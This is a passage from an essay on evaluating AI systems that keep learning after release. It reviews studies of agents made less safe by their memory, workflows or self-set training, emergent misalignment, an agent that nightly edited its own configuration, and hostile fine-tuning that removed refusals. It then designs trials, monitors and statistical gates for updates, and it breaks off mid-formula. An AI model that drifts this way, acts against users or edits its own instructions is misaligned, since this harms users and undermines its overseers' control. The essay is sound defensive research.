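The coding assistant changes its notes and its weights in the same month. Comparing it with the frozen copy shows the total effect of both changes but not how much each contributed. To find out, the developer can test all four combinations of old and new weights and notes. Suppose the assistant complies with 2% of harmful requests before either change, 3% with only the new weights, 5% with only the new notes, and 9% with both. The new weights alone add one percentage point and the new notes alone add three, so the rate would be 6% if the effects simply added up. The other three points appear only when the new weights and new notes are combined, so a developer who tested each change alone would miss them.

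In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow in separate experiments on different systems. They call the harmful results misevolution.

The largest loss of safety came from memory. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code and produced working malicious code for 0.6%. When it could see these strategies, it refused 54.4% and produced working malicious code for 20.6%. The remaining 25% ended in neither outcome, so refusals fell much more than successful attacks rose. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9% and cut successful attacks to 13.1%, reversing roughly a third of the damage. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and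 colleagues, 2026) likewise found that fixed warnings in the prompt were not enough in tests with misleading memories and biased feedback.

In another memory test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. One medical assistant was given memories in which reassuring patients had earned good ratings. When a patient had been shot, it suggested deep breathing. Across 40 such cases and seven models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the business 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. A warning in the prompt reduced the rate to 51.4%. The test shows that bad memories can make agents act this way, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary learning would produce such memories.

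The workflow experiment started with a single step, in which Qwen2.5-72B answered a programming request. An optimiser then searched over 20 rounds for a workflow that solved more programming problems. The selected workflow had the model make three independent attempts, then combined them or picked the best. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Adding a safety instruction at the final step reduced successful attacks only to 77.5%.

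Shao and colleagues found that the final step favoured detailed answers, including malicious ones. If the attempts were independent and the final step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did, or in $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of cases. This is close to the observed 5.6%, which fits their finding, although attempts at the same request are never fully independent. An engineer who added three attempts by hand would probably have caused the same loss.

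For systems that change their weights, the main test case was Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding tasks, solves them, and learns from a program that checks its answers. All the models trained this way became less safe on standard sets of harmful requests, although Shao and colleagues note that the self-written tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. A later round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero training. A different agent, trained on its own curriculum to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing sites.

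The tool results are harder to interpret. Agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier task, and on average 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. But the main results don't include agents that attempted the second task without a saved tool. Models often write insecure code anyway, so the figure shows that such agents can be unsafe, but not how much learning contributed.

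### Further training and refusals

Developers saw this problem when updating model weights, before they built self-changing systems. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could make a model less safe even when the training examples were harmless. Several later studies found the same, according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which points out that filters for toxic text cannot catch examples that contain nothing toxic.

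One explanation is that refusal training is shallow. It mainly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small part of the weights, so later training easily overwrites it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) locates the damage near the model's output, in the mechanism that produces a refusal, and argues that this explains why safety breaks easily and why developers can readily restore it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal signals associated with refusal while a model with 8 billion weights trained on ten harmful examples. The signals weakened and changed direction, which general forgetting doesn't adequately explain. Overwritten refusals can't fully explain what happened in Absolute Zero, because some of its models were base models, which have had little training in refusing.

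The choice of harmless examples matters too. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when a model trained to give harmless answers to harmless requests it had wrongly refused also becomes more willing to answer harmful ones. The assistant in the Oxford post's example is trained in a similar way, by learning from users who object to its refusals.

Some kinds of training may avoid the loss. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when its answer to, say, a maths problem is correct, and pays a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. For one request, let $p_{\text{ref}}(r)$ be the original probability that the model takes a course $r$, such as refusing, and let $g(r)$ be the chance that this course earns the reward. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty,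 the best behaviour after training is

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{\sum_{r'} p_{\text{ref}}(r')\,e^{g(r')/\beta}}.$$

If a model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and training rewards neither response, the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. But if complying always earns the reward, refusing never does, and $\beta = 0.5$, the weight on complying grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and the compliance rate rises from 2% to $0.148/(0.148+0.98) \approx 13\%$. More generally, Cho and colleagues prove that safety stays the same when success and safety are statistically independent. They also report that models with 7 and 32 billion parameters kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful requests after such training in maths or code.

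The theorem treats each request separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on code can change its answers to requests outside the training data. Absolute Zero also learned from answers that a program had checked, yet Shao and colleagues found a loss of safety. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on an existing set of maths problems and stopped early, while Absolute Zero set its own tasks. Either difference might explain why the results conflict, so a developer shouldn't assume that verifiable rewards are safe for a system that chooses what to practise.

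### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides weakening refusals, further training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task becomes misaligned on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats it as distinct from the loss of refusals, since a model may start giving harmful advice to people who asked for nothing harmful. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with one trained on matching harmless data, which separates the effect of the harmful data from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

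Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and it grew more severe with model size. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. But in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three datasets, such as bad medical advice. One of the four had been given extra text about well-behaved AI during its initial training. It behaved better before fine-tuning, but the extra text gave it no real protection against becoming misaligned afterward. The studies used different models, data and standards for counting a model as misaligned, so it is too early to call the effect rare or universal.

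The cause is also in dispute. Training might strengthen a misaligned character the model can already play, the model might infer a harmful intention from the examples, or the training process itself might be the cause.

The coding assistant could pick up such lessons by accident. Insecure code often works, so users accept it, and Sunday's training then rewards it. The experiments used datasets made up of bad examples, a much higher proportion than the assistant would see, and they don't show how much insecure code in an otherwise ordinary week would be enough to teach the same lessons.

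### Is self-modification the cause?

Much of this evidence suggests that self-modification itself doesn't cause the loss of safety. Fine-tuning a model on data that engineers chose can make it less safe in the same way. Workflows extracted once from a fixed set of tasks also reduced safety, and a person could have written similar ones.

Before-and-after tests with a frozen copy can't show whether the system's own choices contributed to a loss of safety, because the frozen copy receives no new training or text. Testing this requires a third copy that receives the same amount of new material, chosen by people. For the coding assistant, engineers could write one team's notes and select one week's training examples. If this copy lost as much safety as the one that taught itself, the loss would come from further learning in general. If it lost less, the assistant's own choices would be part of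 the problem.

Either way, self-modification makes the losses harder to prevent, because the system keeps learning after its last safety training.

### Do stronger models avoid the losses?

The evidence on whether stronger models are safer is mixed. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest rise on the browser requests but the second-largest in the home. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use memories about their users, found that larger models in the same family were not reliably safer. In a test designed to make irrelevant memories leak into answers, most models let this happen in more than 40% of their answers.

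Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as assistants to software developers. The agents had notes on routine work and received 20 requests that could lead them to expose a password or similar secret. In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more frequent as the notes grew. Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase, while GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (two of 20 requests) on one platform and 30% (six of 20) on the other. The test used few requests and developers have since released stronger models, so these results are better evidence that the problem persisted in early 2026 than of how large it is now.

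### What a passed test can hide

Testing only before and after learning can't show when a decline began or whether it is continuing. That takes a longer trial. It can also miss harmful material that the system has stored but not yet used. In tests by Mao and colleagues, all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 did harm in the three benign tasks that ended each trial. One combination wrote unsafe skills that applied very broadly, never retrieved them during those tasks, and scored zero for harm. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that a low attack success rate after a repair doesn't show whether the developer has removed the cause or only blocked one instance of it.

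The choice of test questions also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions, so a short list might miss it. Some remedies make it harder to detect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which, after three mitigations, misalignment was less frequent and appeared only in certain contexts, some of them entirely innocent. Ordinary test questions might never create those contexts.

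The developer can supplement the test by searching the notes for unsafe instructions, including ones the assistant has never followed. The developer can't search the weights that way, so testing them takes more varied questions, including requests involving the kinds of work the assistant learned from that month.

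## Testing the course of learning before release

A month-long comparison with a frozen copy shows how one assistant changed while working for one set of teams. With other teams, it would have written different notes and trained on different code, and its attack success rate might have ended at 3% or 15%. Before releasing the assistant with learning switched on, the developer wants to know how different future uses might change it.

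Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators of systems that change themselves should study trajectories instead of single snapshots. Their two goals are to map the kinds of behaviour a system could develop, with the likelihood of each, and to forecast how a particular copy will change. This position paper proposes methods but reports no trials.

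### Three levels of learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the lessons are kept:

- **In-context:** the temporary adaptation within a session that even a fixed model shows.
- **Storage-based:** the system writes to an external store, such as notes or skills, and reads it in later sessions.
- **Parameter-based:** experience after release changes the weights, or the design of the agent itself.

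The coding assistant learns at all three levels. Its Sunday training is a borderline case because the definition is meant for systems that adapt automatically and leaves out new versions that a company releases deliberately.

Nobody can follow billions of weights from week to week, so the proposal is to track a behavioural profile of the system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses requests. Psychologists similarly describe a person by a few stable traits. However, a profile leaves out individual facts and permissions, so one assistant could do much more damage than another with the same profile if only the first has a customer's password in its notes.

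### A trial for the coding assistant

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to run learning systems in sandboxes for a long time and pause the learning at regular intervals to test the systems.

All teams share one set of weights, so each copy of the system has to include several teams. The developer makes twenty copies, each with its own weights and ten simulated teams, and runs them all through twelve simulated weeks, including the Sunday training.

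| Copies | Simulated users | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same ten ordinary teams for every copy; notes start empty | How much results differ by chance |
| 5 | Ten different ordinary teams for each copy; notes start empty | How much results depend on the users |
| 5 | Ten different ordinary teams for each copy; notes start with entries from early testers | Whether the starting notes matter |
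| 5 | Nine ordinary teams and one hostile team | Whether one team can change the assistant for the others |

Language models play the programmers. They react to the code they get, so a bad answer in week 2 can affect what they ask for in week 3. Members of the hostile team pose as security testers, ask for slightly more each week, and approve only answers that go further than the last.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a proposal for testing agents that improve themselves, offers a good pattern for the tests. It saves six states of each system, one before any learning and five along the way, and tests each state several times to separate random variation in the model's answers from the effect of learning.

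The assistant's developer could run tests at the start and after weeks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12. Each test has 1,000 harmful requests (100 for each team's notes), ordinary programming tasks and a check for insecure code. The copies with empty notes are identical at the start, so the trial takes a little over 100 tests, plus retests of a frozen copy. The trial also takes 240 training runs, which may cost more than the tests.

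The developer should write the decision rule before seeing any results. The rule might allow learning until the last test at which every ordinary copy's attack success rate was within two percentage points of the frozen copy's. In the hostile group, the same limit would apply to the nine innocent teams. If all the copies pass up to week 8 and one fails at week 12, the released assistant may learn for eight weeks, then keeps working without learning until the developer has run a new trial. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this gated adaptation, meaning that a system may not accumulate experience beyond the point where predictions are reliable.

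A rule like this also needs a retest before a failure counts, because a failure can occur by chance. If the true rate stays at 3%, the difference between two tests of 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 0.76 points. Fifteen ordinary copies with five later tests each give 75 comparisons, and in roughly a quarter of trials at least one of them would exceed the two-point limit by chance.

### What the spread between copies shows

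Suppose the ten copies with different ordinary teams comply with 4% of harmful requests on average at week 12. If every copy is between 3% and 5%, chance could explain the differences, and any overall rise probably comes from something the copies share, such as the training recipe. But the same average could come from nine copies at 2% and one at 22%. In that case, the training recipe is safe for most customers, but something in one copy's history was unsafe. The developer can read that copy's notes, look at what its users accepted, and rerun it from earlier snapshots to find the week when it changed.

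The group with identical teams helps explain a wide spread in outcomes. If its copies finish close together while the others scatter, the outcome depends mostly on the users, and the developer can look for the kind of team that causes trouble. If its copies scatter as well, the outcome depends on small accidents, such as which of two equally good solutions the assistant happened to write in the first week, and knowing the customers would be little help in predicting it.

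Even if all ten copies stay safe, the test can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, a one-in-four chance that the real product goes wrong. If each history has a probability $p$ of going wrong, all ten copies stay safe with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is still 5% when $p \approx 0.26$. The real product has one set of weights and gets only one history. To lower the limit to 1%, the developer would need about 300 copies that all stay safe, and the simulated teams would still have to resemble the real ones. No comparable calculation exists for attackers, because they don't behave at random and will look for the history that fails.

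### Forecasting and pausing

The trial also produces data for a predictive monitor. Each example contains a saved state, what the users did next, and the behaviour that the evaluators measured afterwards. If $b_t$ is the behavioural profile of state $A_t$ and $x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+h}$ are the inputs expected over the next $h$ steps, the monitor is a function

$$\hat{b}_{t+h} = F(A_t, x_{t+1}, \ldots, x_{t+h}).$$

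The monitor might predict that the assistant will comply with 3% of harmful requests in four weeks, with a 90% range of 2% to 4.5%. It is well calibrated if about nine in ten such ranges contain the result. The developer could train the monitor on fifteen copies of the assistant, test it on the other five, and check whether it is more accurate than the simplest forecast, that nothing will change.

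After release, learning pauses if a result falls outside the expected range. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a system becomes unpredictable or moves towards behaviour nobody has studied. By this logic, an unexpectedly good result should also stop the learning, because the developer can no longer predict how the system will change.

Such a monitor probably wouldn't work well yet. Twenty copies with five later tests each supply only 100 examples, far too few to learn from the weights directly, so the monitor would have to rely on summaries such as recent corrections and earlier scores. Long forecasts are even harder because the assistant's answers influence what users ask next. Pacchiardi and colleagues give one existing example, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence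 builds up in its context, but it covers only learning within a session.

### Why a trial can mislead

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede two obstacles, both taken from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The first is chaos. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two copies grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the evaluator can tolerate a difference of $\Delta$, forecasts are useful for a time

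$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

Suppose an error in the measured starting state doubles every week, and the evaluator can accept a forecast error of up to two percentage points. An evaluator who knows the starting state to within 0.1 points can forecast about 4.3 weeks ahead. Measuring it ten times more precisely adds only 3.3 weeks. Weather forecasters have the same problem, although they know the governing equations well.

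The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, patterns it settles into and tends to stay in. Suppose the coding assistant happens to write an early note that a team dislikes questions. It stops asking, the team gets used to that, and every smooth session seems to confirm the note. A different first week might have led to an assistant that asks before each risky step. If all twenty copies happen to settle into this careful pattern, the trial won't reveal the other one. Starting some copies with different notes covers more possibilities, but the trial could still miss some patterns.

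One pair of diverging copies can demonstrate chaos, and one copy that settles into different behaviour from the rest can reveal another attractor, but no finite number of trials can show that neither exists. An attacker can also steer the system into a region that the trials never reached, and the resulting bad behaviour may persist after the attack ends.

Whether real assistants behave like this is an open question. Pacchiardi and colleagues think it plausible, want evaluators to start measuring it on today's systems, and hope that developers can prevent it through design. One of their suggestions is a contractive update rule, under which each update brings two nearby states closer together. This would make long forecasts possible, but partly by making the assistant forget what it learned. If updates shrink every difference by 10% a week, only 28% of the difference made by the first week's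 lessons is left after twelve weeks.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue that evaluations expire. They cite a report about OpenClaw, an open agent program, in which an agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. A trial of a few sessions would probably have missed it.

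### Faking months of memory

Twelve simulated weeks may be too short for a system that customers will use for years. Testers could start the trial with a long made-up memory, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that chains of cause and effect are hard to fake. For example, a failed database change in March might lead a team to adopt a rule in May, which the assistant must weigh against an urgent request in August. An invented memory would have to agree with the code history, the error reports and the messages of everyone involved. If it doesn't, the inconsistencies might change how the assistant behaves.

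Evaluators could replay a real record instead, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with the Enron mailbox. The events are then consistent with each other, but the people in the record can't respond to what the agent does. If the agent insults a customer, the customer's next message is still friendly. A small group of volunteers who use the assistant for six months before its general release would provide both consistent events and real reactions. That is slow, and the developer may have a newer model to sell by the time the trial ends. The LessWrong post also mentions testing snapshots at intervals during use, which gives realistic memories but means testing the system after people have started to depend on it.

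### What the system could become

Knowing how the assistant usually turns out is useful for evaluating refusals. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, the developer needs to know what the assistant *could* learn, because one bad learning history could be enough to cause serious harm. Tests of the version at release may badly understate what it could learn, especially if the developer kept dangerous material out of the training data.

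Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have faced this problem for years. Users can retrain such a model however they like, and nobody can recall it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues took the role of an attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

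The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model scored one point higher than the company's o3 model on one test and lower on the rest. The two scored about the same on outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level.

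For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. The original model had never refused in these tests, so removing refusals could not raise the score, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores matter less now than the method.

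*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and would judge a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short of the worst case, including using small datasets and simple tools, and never training the model on the documents they had filtered out.

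#### How much filtering helps

Thorough filtering of a model's original training data seems to help a good deal against retraining. The Singapore document reports that filtering biohazard text made a model over ten times more resistant to learning biohazard-related capabilities through fine-tuning than methods applied after the original training did. Wallace and colleagues had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's original training. After similar training against refusals, gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such reduction. The two results are probably compatible, because halving a dataset still leaves half of it to learn from, and gpt-oss and o4-mini differed in other ways too.

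Filtering a model's training data helps less against what the model later learns from text. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it gets through a search or a tool. A coding assistant could also keep such information in its notes. The LessWrong post adds that an attacker could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect the whole dataset before training.

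#### How far the precedent carries over

Someone who attacks an open-weight model has much more freedom than a user of the coding assistant. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences against malicious fine-tuning, assumes that the attacker chooses the data, the training goal, the learning rate and the number of updates. The attack succeeds only if the model complies and stays competent. Users of the assistant control only what they type and accept. The developer controls the rest, and can pause learning or restore an old snapshot. Worst-case fine-tuning may therefore overstate what hostile users could achieve.

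OpenAI's study may understate the danger in other respects. Its attacker had a fixed budget and a small dataset, but a released assistant can learn for years from thousands of well-meaning experts, some of whom know things that nobody has published. The study also mainly tested changes to the model's weights, while an assistant can gain abilities from notes as well. Finally, OpenAI gave importance to how its model compared with others available at the time, which is a poor guide to the risk from a system that keeps improving.

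The developer could therefore take three measurements. Suppose it won't release an assistant that can solve more than 40% of a set of difficult hacking tasks:

- The version at release solves 10%.
- After twelve weeks with hostile experts who can act only as users, it solves 18%.
- With weights trained for hacking by the developer's best methods, and notes written by specialists, it solves 45%.

The assistant passes under the trial's conditions, but its safety depends on the update rule. The developer would have to protect that rule, filter what goes into the notes and the Sunday training, and repeat the measurements whenever the rule or the underlying model changes. If the last figure had been 25%, the developer could worry much less about these controls, though long use might still add something the specialists hadn't thought of.

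### What benchmarks of continual learning measure

Several benchmarks from 2026 test learning over many tasks and could supply parts of such a trial. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The agents keep their notes and skills while the weights stay frozen. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best among 17 combinations of model and software, passing 47.7% of the levels when it could revise a failed submission once. This score doesn't separate what the agent could do at the start from what it learned during the tasks.

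Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, isolate the effect of experience by running each agent twice on a series of machine-learning problems, once with everything it had kept from earlier problems and once from scratch. All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience. The average advantage was 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the allotted time, but 1.2 points by the deadline. They repeated the comparison for only one agent, so the study provides little evidence about how much an agent's learning varies from one run to another.

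Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, put notes and weight changes on the same scale. A system solves visual puzzles, some of which return later in a new form, and pays for hints and wrong answers. The share it has learned is

$$L = \frac{U_0 - U}{\Lambda},$$

where $U$ is the share of its budget that it spends, $U_0$ is what it spends if the experimenters wipe its memory before each puzzle, and $\Lambda$ is the most that a perfect memory could save. If wiping the memory raises spending from 45% to 60%, and a perfect memory would have brought it down to 30%, then $L = 0.5$.

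Afterwards, Lenton and colleagues freeze the system and test it on familiar and new kinds of puzzle. The best agent that learned through notes and stored programs saved 74% of its spending on familiar kinds but only 7% on new ones, and the 7% could be due to chance. A smaller model, whose weights they trained to imitate a stronger model, saved 57% on familiar kinds and 29% on new ones. These results give some support to Byrnes's view that text can't replace every kind of learning. They also suggest that safety tests of new weights should include tasks less like the system's recent work than tests of new notes do, although solving puzzles is very different from refusing requests.

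All three benchmarks score how well an agent does its work, and none of their main measures covers refusals or harmful actions. Continual-ARC would be fairly easy to extend, because an evaluator could send harmful requests to the frozen system at the end. Its published results all come from one fixed sequence of puzzles, so the evaluator would also have to run other sequences to see how much the outcomes vary.

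## Deciding whether to accept an update

A trial before release can show how the coding assistant tends to develop. After release, the developer must decide every Sunday night whether to replace the current weights, which still work, with that week's new set. An acceptance test is a test that a proposed update must pass before the developer commits it, which here means sending the new weights to all 1,000 teams.

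Developers of fixed models can use the same statistics when they replace one model with another. But a system that updates every week, or every few hours, repeats the decision so often that small tolerances and error rates add up.

### Two errors and a sample size

A test uses a limited number of prompts, so chance affects the result. The developer may accept an update that has made the assistant less safe, or reject one that has done no harm. Rejecting every update rules out the first error, but then the assistant never learns, so a useful test has to limit both errors.

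Suppose the version that passed the first full evaluation refuses 99% of harmful requests, and the developer will tolerate a loss of less than one percentage point. Finding no loss in a small test isn't enough, because a version that refuses only 98% still has a better than one-in-three chance of refusing 50 prompts in a row. The test should instead put the burden of proof on the update. Medical statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The developer sends $n$ harmful prompts to each version, measures the refusal rates $\hat p_0$ (original) and $\hat p_k$ (candidate), and accepts the candidate only if

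$$(\hat p_0-\hat p_k)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)+\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n}}<0.01.$$

The second term allows for chance variation in the sample. With it, an update that has lost exactly one point passes about 5% of the time, and one that has lost two points almost never passes. Suppose each version gets 1,225 prompts and the original complies with 12 of them. The developer accepts a candidate that complies with 15, because the left side is 0.94 points, but rejects one that complies with 17, because the left side is 1.13 points.

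The number 1,225 comes from the second kind of error. If an update that has lost nothing should pass 80% of the time, each version needs

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.99\times 0.01}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}225$$

prompts, where 0.842 is the value of the normal distribution that corresponds to 80%. (The calculation treats the two sets of prompts as independent samples and uses the normal approximation, which is rough when failures are this rare.) Because the tolerated loss is squared, halving it to half a point raises the number to about 4,900, and a tenth of a point takes about 122,000.

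Sending both versions the same prompts usually helps, since they tend to fail on the same ones. If the versions differ on only 1% of the prompts, with one refusing and the other complying, about 620 prompts are enough by the same approximation.

The developer can't test only refusals, because an assistant that refused every request would pass. It might add tests of programming ability and of whether the assistant writes insecure code. If an update must pass all three tests, the chance of accepting one that has lost the full margin on any of them is still at most 5%. But a harmless update passes all three only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time if the results are independent, so the developer needs larger samples in the other tests whenever it adds one.

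### Losing one point at a time

Small losses can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each candidate only with last week's version. With a tolerance of one percentage point per update, an assistant that originally refused 99% of harmful requests could refuse only 79% after 20 weekly updates, even if the test made no errors. Comparing every candidate with the original instead keeps the rate at 98% or higher, as long as the test is correct.

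Drug regulators have long faced a problem that statisticians call bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last one approved, approved drugs can gradually get worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether this would also happen to medical software that keeps learning. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, and was considering whether to let companies make later changes under a plan agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the risk is greater with software because companies can change a program much faster and more cheaply than a drug.

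They simulated software that decides whether a patient has a disease. The software was scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To be approved, a new version had to be better on at least one score and no more than five points worse on the other. The policies differed in which earlier versions the new one was compared with. The table shows sensitivity at the end of three simulations, averaged over 50 runs. Specificity was similar, except for the unchanged version in the third simulation.

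| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then swing down and up | Developer retrains on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

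In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which score fell. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates together lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the company compared proposals only with the latest version, it adopted about nine updates and lost around seven points.

The second simulation shows a weakness in comparing candidates only with the original version. The software improved for fifteen rounds and was then far better than the original, so a candidate could lose much of that gain and still pass. The company approved 42 updates on average, many of which made the software worse. This weakness hardly matters for the coding assistant's refusal rate, which has almost no room to rise from 99%, but it matters a great deal for programming ability, which the developer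 hopes will improve. Comparing each candidate with every approved version protects both the starting level and the gains.

The third simulation suggests that caution mainly delays improvement. All the policies that allowed updates ended with sensitivity within about a percentage point of each other. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the strictest of them and 92.2% for a company that approved every update without testing.

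All this assumes that the patient population stays the same. In a final simulation, proposed updates were worse on average but looked better at certain times, and some of them passed the strictest policy. Specificity ended at 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for a company that never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such policies control errors only when the data come from one unchanging population. The coding assistant's developer faces the same difficulty if users invent new kinds of harmful request, because an update that looks safe on earlier attacks can do badly on later ones.

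### An error budget for many updates

Even with the right reference, a worse update can pass by chance. If 50 updates have each lost exactly one point and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$. The coding assistant would take almost a year to produce 50 updates, while Composer, at its fastest rate of one release every five hours, would take about ten days.

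Comparing each candidate with the original model also limits the damage from wrongly accepting an update. The next candidate will probably inherit the loss and, if it does, will fail the same test 95% of the time, which should prompt the developer to investigate. If the developer compares candidates with last week's version instead, the degraded model becomes the reference, so an inherited loss no longer counts against the next candidate.

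If the developer wants to make even one wrong acceptance unlikely, it can treat the 5% as a budget for the system's whole life and spend less of it on each test. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one suitable schedule, in which the $k$-th test has an error rate of

$$\alpha_k=\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

Test $k$ is allowed a $\frac{5\%}{k(k+1)}$ chance of accepting a harmful update, which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, and 0.045% for the tenth. Since $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac{1}{k+1}$, neighbouring terms cancel and the infinite sum is exactly 5%. The chance of ever accepting a harmful update is therefore at most 5%, however many updates the system proposes, even if the tests are not independent.

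A stricter error rate requires more prompts, but the number grows slowly. For the coding assistant, the first test needs about 1,555 prompts per version, the tenth about 3,425, and the fifty-second about 4,900. A developer who knows in advance that there will be 52 tests can divide the error budget equally among them and use about 3,080 prompts per version each time.

Rejected candidates also use up the budget, because $k$ counts every test, not just acceptances. If only acceptances counted, a system could propose variations of the same bad update until one passed. Each test must also use fresh prompts, because candidates will gradually adapt to reused ones. A restart must not reset $k$ to one.

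Wu and colleagues set a stricter standard than the coding assistant's developer does. They require statistical evidence that a candidate is better than the current version, where the Gödel machine required a formal proof. There is at least a 95% probability that every accepted change is an improvement, in which case the slow decline can't happen, even though each comparison is with the latest version. This rule suits programming ability, but it would block nearly every update if applied to refusals, because a version that already refuses 99% of the requests it should refuse can't improve by more than one percentage point. The developer therefore has to tolerate small losses in refusals, and it needs to compare candidates with a fixed reference to keep those losses from accumulating.

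They tested their ideas on a program that adjusted its own settings for numerical integration. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sample problems, 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each 40 rounds long, included at least one change that didn't improve it. They also give a sample size that works for any score between 0 and 1, without assuming that failures are rare. With this method, confirming a one-point gain in the first test takes about 203,000 prompts. The earlier figure of 1,555 is much smaller mostly because it takes into account that refusal rates near 99% vary little between samples.

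### How strict the budget should be

Several groups have built automatic gates for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools, and they disagree about what to limit. The gate in *PACE* (2026) limits the error for each candidate and not for the whole run. It works like a bet. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and gives each test task $i$ a score $X_i$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the candidate did better than the current version. After $n$ tasks the stake is

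$$E_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+\lambda X_i),$$

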